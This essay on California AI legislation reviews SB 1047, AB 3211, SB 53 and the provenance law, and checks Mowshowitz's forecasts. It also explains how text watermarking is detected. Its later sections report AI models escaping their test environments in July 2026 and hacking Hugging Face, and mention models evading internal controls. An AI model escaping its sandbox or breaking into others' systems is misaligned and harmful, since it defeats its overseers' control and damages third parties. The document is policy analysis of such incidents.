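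The bill's drafting history supports Mowshowitz. In the 22 August draft, as CalMatters reproduces it, Wicks struck "text" from the findings at the start of the bill and replaced "academic dishonesty", a worry about AI-written essays, with "defamation". A court would probably conclude that she meant to drop text. The duty to mark content also applied only to providers whose systems could produce things that falsely appeared "to depict real-life persons, objects, places, entities, or events". A made-up news story arguably depicts an event, but "depict" fits a picture much better.

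That condition protects text less than it seems to, because it applies to the system as a whole and not to each output. ChatGPT could make realistic images, so OpenAI would have met the condition, and the duty would then have covered all the synthetic content the system produced. Whether that content included ChatGPT's essays again depends on how the word "including" is read. A developer whose model wrote only text would have had a better defence. Mowshowitz's reading is probably what Wicks intended, but she could have made it clear with a few more words.

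The rules for platforms were worded even more loosely. They required an "unknown provenance" label on user content that lacked provenance data, and they did not limit "content" to pictures and sound. Read literally, they would have made a large messaging service put that label on ordinary text messages.

### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz thought the new version was a vast improvement but still opposed it. He no longer expected anything dramatic to happen if it passed, and he accepted that someone who saw fake audio and video as a big short-term problem could reasonably support it. He didn't think deepfakes were a big enough problem to justify the annoyance, and he saw some risk that the burden would be much broader than it appeared. The loose wording about text and platform labels gives that concern some support.

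Mowshowitz was confident that the federal government would deal with deepfakes if necessary, and thought acting slightly late would do little harm. This confidence is hard to reconcile with his pessimism about Congress on SB 1047. His tolerance for delay is easier to defend, since lawmakers can tighten a rule on deepfakes after the problem grows, while a law meant to prevent catastrophes is of little use if it passes after one has happened.

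Deepfakes had already caused some harm, though. The Assembly's analysis cites a multinational firm whose Hong Kong office lost HK$200 million after scammers used deepfakes to stage a video meeting. AB 3211 would have done little for that firm, because the fraud took place in a meeting rather than on a social network, and scammers can choose tools that don't add watermarks. The bill's limited effect on people determined to deceive is a better reason for Mowshowitz's verdict than his claim that deepfakes are a minor problem.

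### Why OpenAI supported it

Mowshowitz spent several days asking officials for OpenAI's letter to Wicks but did not get it. He had only Reuters' summary, which did not make clear whether OpenAI offered its support before or after the rewrite. According to Reuters, the company thought watermarking and similar measures were especially important in an election year. The bill would have taken effect in July 2026, too late to help with the 2024 election.

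He suggests three motives. OpenAI may have hoped that AB 3211 would relieve the pressure on Newsom to sign SB 1047 or some other bill. It may have expected to comply more easily than its competitors. Or it may have thought the bill was a good idea, though he doubted that this was the main reason.

Mowshowitz's evidence for the competitive motive is a text watermark that OpenAI had reportedly held back for about a year, despite considering it 99.9 percent effective. He attributes the delay to business, because people who use ChatGPT to write essays and emails would rather others did not know.

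A simple version of such a system uses a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the model chooses favoured words more often. Ordinary writing would contain about 100 favoured words in every 200. If a watermarked essay contained 150 in 200, the probability of that happening by chance would be far below one in a billion. A 20-word message with the same proportion would contain 15 favoured words instead of 10, and ordinary writing reaches 15 about one time in fifty. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the length of the text. Heavy editing also weakens the signal.

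Mowshowitz wrote that no other company was known to have technology similar to OpenAI's text watermarking system. But Google had announced in May 2024 that SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, could mark AI-generated text. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited this in June, after industry groups claimed that no program could watermark text. The announcement shows that OpenAI wasn't the only company with this kind of technology, though it doesn't show that SynthID was as accurate as OpenAI's system.

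LessWrong commenters also doubted that the technology gave OpenAI much of an advantage. One recalled the computer scientist Scott Aaronson saying that a single OpenAI engineer had built a prototype fairly quickly. Another thought he could build a basic version in about a month with a provider's help, though it would identify text only weakly. A sceptic asked why academics had not released one if it was so easy, and someone suggested that nobody would use it unless forced to.

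The August post also mistakenly links OpenAI's system to the old 99 percent exemption. A watermark detector recognises only text that carries the watermark, so it could not have identified ChatGPT's earlier, unmarked output. OpenAI would not have needed the exemption once it had switched the watermark on.

A text watermark would have given OpenAI little advantage under a bill that left text out. The competitive motive fits the April version much better than the one before the Senate in late August, as Mowshowitz partly recognises. By then the bill was close to what OpenAI had already promised. In July 2023, it and six other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had told the White House that they would develop watermarks or provenance data for AI-generated audio and visual content. OpenAI had also said that it would attach metadata to ChatGPT's images using C2PA, a technical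 standard from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft. OpenAI may have supported the bill because complying would take little extra work, though metadata that a screenshot removes might not have been "difficult to remove" enough to comply.

Mowshowitz's more serious charge is that OpenAI is inconsistent. He argues that nobody can reasonably support AB 3211 and then say that California should leave AI to the federal government. But OpenAI had asked for federal regulation of *frontier models*, and in the same letter it saw "a role for states to play" on subjects such as deepfakes. Mowshowitz knows about the remark on states but rejects it as a defence because he sees AB 3211, like SB 1047, as a state law that would in effect be federal.

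Mowshowitz is right that SB 1047 and AB 3211 would both have applied in practice at least throughout the United States, as Ball also expected. A company is unlikely to build one image generator for California and another for Nevada. If OpenAI objected to one state setting rules for the whole country, it had the same reason to oppose AB 3211, which covered far more developers.

Supporters of AB 3211 told the Senate committee that fake media threatened national security, citing fake photos of an attack on the Pentagon that had caused the US stock market to plunge, so national security doesn't clearly distinguish the two bills either. OpenAI could still argue that judging the risk of a biological weapon takes federal expertise, while checking an image for provenance data doesn't. That would be a reason to treat the bills differently, but OpenAI would be giving up the broader argument that one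 state should not regulate AI for everyone.

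## What became of both bills, September 2024 to December 2026

SB 1047 passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May and later passed the Assembly by 48 to 16, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. AB 3211 never reached him.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people use a model and would apply strict standards even when a large system did trivial work.

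Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to rest on evidence about where AI was heading. He did not adopt OpenAI's argument that the federal government should make such rules. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's stated objection that SB 1047 spared small developers. Weeks earlier, Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and Mowshowitz thought he would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. Mowshowitz attributed the veto to fear for the industry, lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions.

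He took the idea of regulating uses more seriously, but thought it could not prevent a catastrophe. People can use a capable general model for almost any purpose, and once a developer has published the weights, nobody can enforce a list of forbidden uses. He expected such rules to fall hardest on the small firms and academics whom SB 1047 had exempted. Ball shared this fear, and pointed out that California already made anyone seeking a state contract document all their uses of generative AI.

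Mowshowitz also argued from share prices that the bill had never threatened the industry. On 17 September, the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent. Technology shares did not visibly react, and they did not react much to the veto either. This is good evidence against the direst predictions but weak evidence against moderate costs. If the bill would have taken 2 percent off Nvidia's value, a 26-point fall in its chances should have raised the share price by about half a percent, which is easy to miss in a day's trading.

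### The compute threshold two years later

Newsom's point about size looks better now than it did in 2024. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

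SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would therefore have needed no safety and security protocol, risk assessment or audit, however capable they were. A costly fine-tune of a covered model would still have needed them.

The state could not easily have closed this gap, because no agency could lower the $100 million threshold. Training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations reaches that threshold only if 10^18 operations cost at least two dollars, and Mowshowitz expected the price to be below one dollar by 2027. The know-your-customer rules used the same definition, so they had the same weakness.

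Anthropic would probably still have needed an SSP and an auditor for its largest models, but SB 1047's requirements would have applied to each model separately, so the company could have released its other models without either.

This only partly vindicates Newsom. He warned about small, specialised models, but these are general models from one of the richest AI companies. A threshold based on a developer's total AI spending would cover them and still exempt startups. SB 1047's supporters assumed that the cost of a single training run was a fair proxy for danger. That assumption has held up poorly, though the law Newsom eventually signed makes a similar one.

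### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, would help the state develop new rules. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Wiener wrote a new bill along these lines, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

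SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review.

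| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Other parties | Cluster operators and auditors | None |
| Published plan | Redacted safety and security protocol | "Frontier AI framework" |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | None prescribed |
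| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Fines on developers | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, mostly after harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but it sets no standard their answers must meet, according to the California Assembly committee analysis *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025). The analysis also shows that legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the law binds only developers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blamed industry lobbying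 for the loss of safety and liability provisions.

SB 53 is stronger than the final SB 1047 in one respect, because a company can be penalized for breaking its own plan before anyone gets hurt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law's transparency, reporting or risk requirements, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. This is much the same as the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic had accepted in July 2024.

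The penalties are small, though. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been more than $10 million for any newly trained covered model, plus damages.

The revenue test also leaves a gap that SB 1047 did not have. A startup with billions from investors but no revenue could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and be required to publish little more than a transparency report for each release. SB 1047 would have covered that model because of its training cost.

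Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the thresholds might fail. Models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The California Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and must aim for ones that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Those aims favour simple numbers over judgements about what a model can do.

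Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for leaving out small models, then a year later signed a bill that leaves out more of them. He may have changed his mind, and he had asked for evidence before acting, but signing the later bill supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that size was not the real reason for the veto.

Mowshowitz's own forecasts were less accurate. He had predicted in the *Guide* that a veto would not lead to a better bill. After the veto, he called SB 1047 probably the "most light touch bill that we were ever going to get" and expected California to turn to regulating uses. But SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047, and it regulates the developers of large models. California has also passed laws on particular uses, such as companion chatbots, so he was partly right about the turn to regulating uses.

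Whether SB 53 improves on SB 1047 depends on what one wanted from the earlier bill. It is worse by the standards of the *Guide* because it keeps the published plan but drops the yearly audit and the link between liability and the plan's quality. The *Guide*'s forecast therefore holds for this law.

SB 53 avoids much of what Ball disliked. It has no open-ended duty of care for courts to interpret, and it resembles the Anthropic proposals he had found sensible. Ball later sat on the advisory group for Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify*, which calls the law "a critical first step", though his role doesn't mean he endorsed everything in the report. He has since joined OpenAI.

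New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws on safety plans and incident reports for frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with SB 53.

### The breakouts of July 2026

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI revealed the incident voluntarily, as California's law did not require the company to report it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener called this gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

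SB 1047 might well have covered the hack. Its duties began before training, and its definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request. If OpenAI's models were above both thresholds, the company would probably have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. It could have argued that the episode did not demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, but that would have been hard to argue after the model had broken into another company. A duty to report would not have prevented the hack, but the bill's safeguards against such behaviour might have, depending on what OpenAI wrote in its SSP and whether the company followed it.

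By November 2026, Newsom wanted much more regulation than SB 1047 would have imposed. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out new recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments.

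These are only recommendations, but Newsom had recently signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let companies choose their own safeguards.

Just after the veto, a Twitter user called Teortaxes predicted that "SB1047 will come back stronger than everyone asking for a veto wanted". Mowshowitz replied that it would instead come back "wrong", meaning as rules on how AI is used. The recommendations target the models themselves, so Teortaxes has been closer so far. Mowshowitz's guess in the same post that particular AI incidents might change Newsom's political incentives has held up better. The *Guide*'s warning that delay would lead to harsher rules also looks sound, although no legislature has adopted such rules yet.

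### The provenance law that replaced AB 3211

On 31 August 2024, the last day of the session, the Senate moved AB 3211 to its inactive file, a list of bills it has set aside without a vote. CalMatters reports that Senator Gonzalez requested the move but gives no reason. A possible reason is that the Legislature already had a narrower bill on the same subject, Josh Becker's SB 942, which Newsom signed that September.

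Most of AB 3211's main ideas returned in SB 942 and in AB 853, which amended it in 2025. AB 853 delayed the first duties by seven months, to 2 August 2026, and added later ones for other businesses. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out the schedule:

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI providers with over a million monthly users | Hidden disclosure in images, video and audio; optional visible label; free public detection tool |
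| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms | Detect provenance data and show it to users |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems without the hidden disclosure |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users include disclosures in what they record, by default |

The hidden disclosure must identify the file, the AI system and its version, and the date. A provider that licenses its system to another company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the disclosure.

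The new law addresses two of Mowshowitz's complaints about AB 3211 by exempting small providers and clearly leaving out text. AB 3211 would also have made providers test their systems against attacks, banned tools designed mainly to strip provenance data, and required yearly reports from platforms. Morgan Lewis lists none of these provisions in the new law, nor the "unknown provenance" label.

The outcome may be less favorable for sites that host open models. From 2027, the law bars them from knowingly offering a system that fails to meet the disclosure requirement, a rule closer to the version of AB 3211 that Mowshowitz called terrible than to the final one. The word "knowingly" protects a site that has been misled, but it doesn't settle what happens when users switch off the marking in their own copies.

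Only the state can sue. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A continuing failure would reach AB 3211's $25,000 maximum for ordinary violations on the fifth day and its $100,000 maximum for deliberate ones on the twentieth. After a year, the penalties would total about $1.8 million.

In early August 2026, legislators were still considering two further changes. AB 2713 would require large platforms to preserve provenance data, including when a user downloads a file. SB 1000 would remove the million-user threshold, which would bring back AB 3211's coverage of small providers. It would also remove the option of a visible label and cut the 96-hour deadline to 72 hours.

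### Two forecasts about Washington

In his August 2024 post, Mowshowitz said he did not expect Congress to pass anything like SB 1047 soon, "even if Harris wins and certainly if Trump wins". More than two years later, Congress has not passed such a law.

In 2025, Congress came closer to blocking state AI laws than to replacing them with federal ones. Government Technology reported that President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation when California's expert report came out. The moratorium did not become law, and California enacted SB 53 a few months later. Mowshowitz's forecast was about Congress, so Trump's executive order of June 2026 does not count against it. In November 2026, Newsom's office still described the federal approach as mainly voluntary.

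A federal safety bill was circulating in Congress by October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said Anthropic had written the bill and objected to its threshold of 10^25 operations. He repeated the objection on 30 November, after Amodei called for federal legislation. He said the leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

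By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and possibly fewer than 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would miss them. But Sacks has a point about cost. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^25 costs $10 million, which plenty of startups can afford. SB 1047's $100 million test would have exempted those startups, but also most of the Claude models. A federal law with a single compute threshold can't both cover those models and exempt the startups.

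Mowshowitz also forecast that the federal government would deal with deepfakes if necessary, and that being "modestly 'too late'" would do little damage. Congress dealt with one kind in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The forecast succeeded here, although California had already acted. In September 2024, Newsom signed SB 926, which created a similar crime, and SB 981, which made social networks set up a way to report and remove such images.

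The federal act does nothing to help people tell real media from fake, the problem AB 3211 addressed. In August 2026, when California's rules had just taken effect, Morgan Lewis still described federal efforts on this as in their "early stages." Congress may have judged labels unnecessary, so the forecast hasn't clearly failed here.

The claim that delay would do little harm is harder to defend. It is plausible for deceptive political videos or hoaxes, which people can learn to distrust. But a law passed the following year does little for a person whose face appears in a fake intimate image. Even if the image is removed promptly, other people have already seen it and perhaps copied it.

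### OpenAI after 2024

Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's support for AB 3211 that the company had "no particular issue with regulating AI at the state level". But in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Legislature, OpenAI (2025) raised concerns about state-level regulation in a letter to Newsom, warning against "a patchwork of state rules". It asked California to treat frontier developers as complying with state law if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI.

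OpenAI had signed that code and committed to work with the federal agency, so it would probably already have met California's requirements under its own proposal. It wanted California to set a model for other states rather than stay out altogether. But a state that accepts whatever a company has agreed with the federal government gives up most of its say over what the agreement contains.

The proposal also bears on Mowshowitz's 2024 test of whether OpenAI would accept SB 1047's duties in a federal law. OpenAI offered California an agreement with a federal agency as a substitute for state rules, rather than asking Congress to enact those duties. This suggests that OpenAI objected to more than which government was in charge.

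The hack of Hugging Face changed OpenAI's position. On 21 August 2026, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that evade a company's internal controls. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards".

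OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53, a law it had opposed. OpenAI's definition fits the incident it had just experienced but would leave out many other ways a model could misbehave during training. Still, OpenAI was asking a state to regulate frontier models more strictly, after telling Wiener in 2024 that regulating them was the federal government's job.
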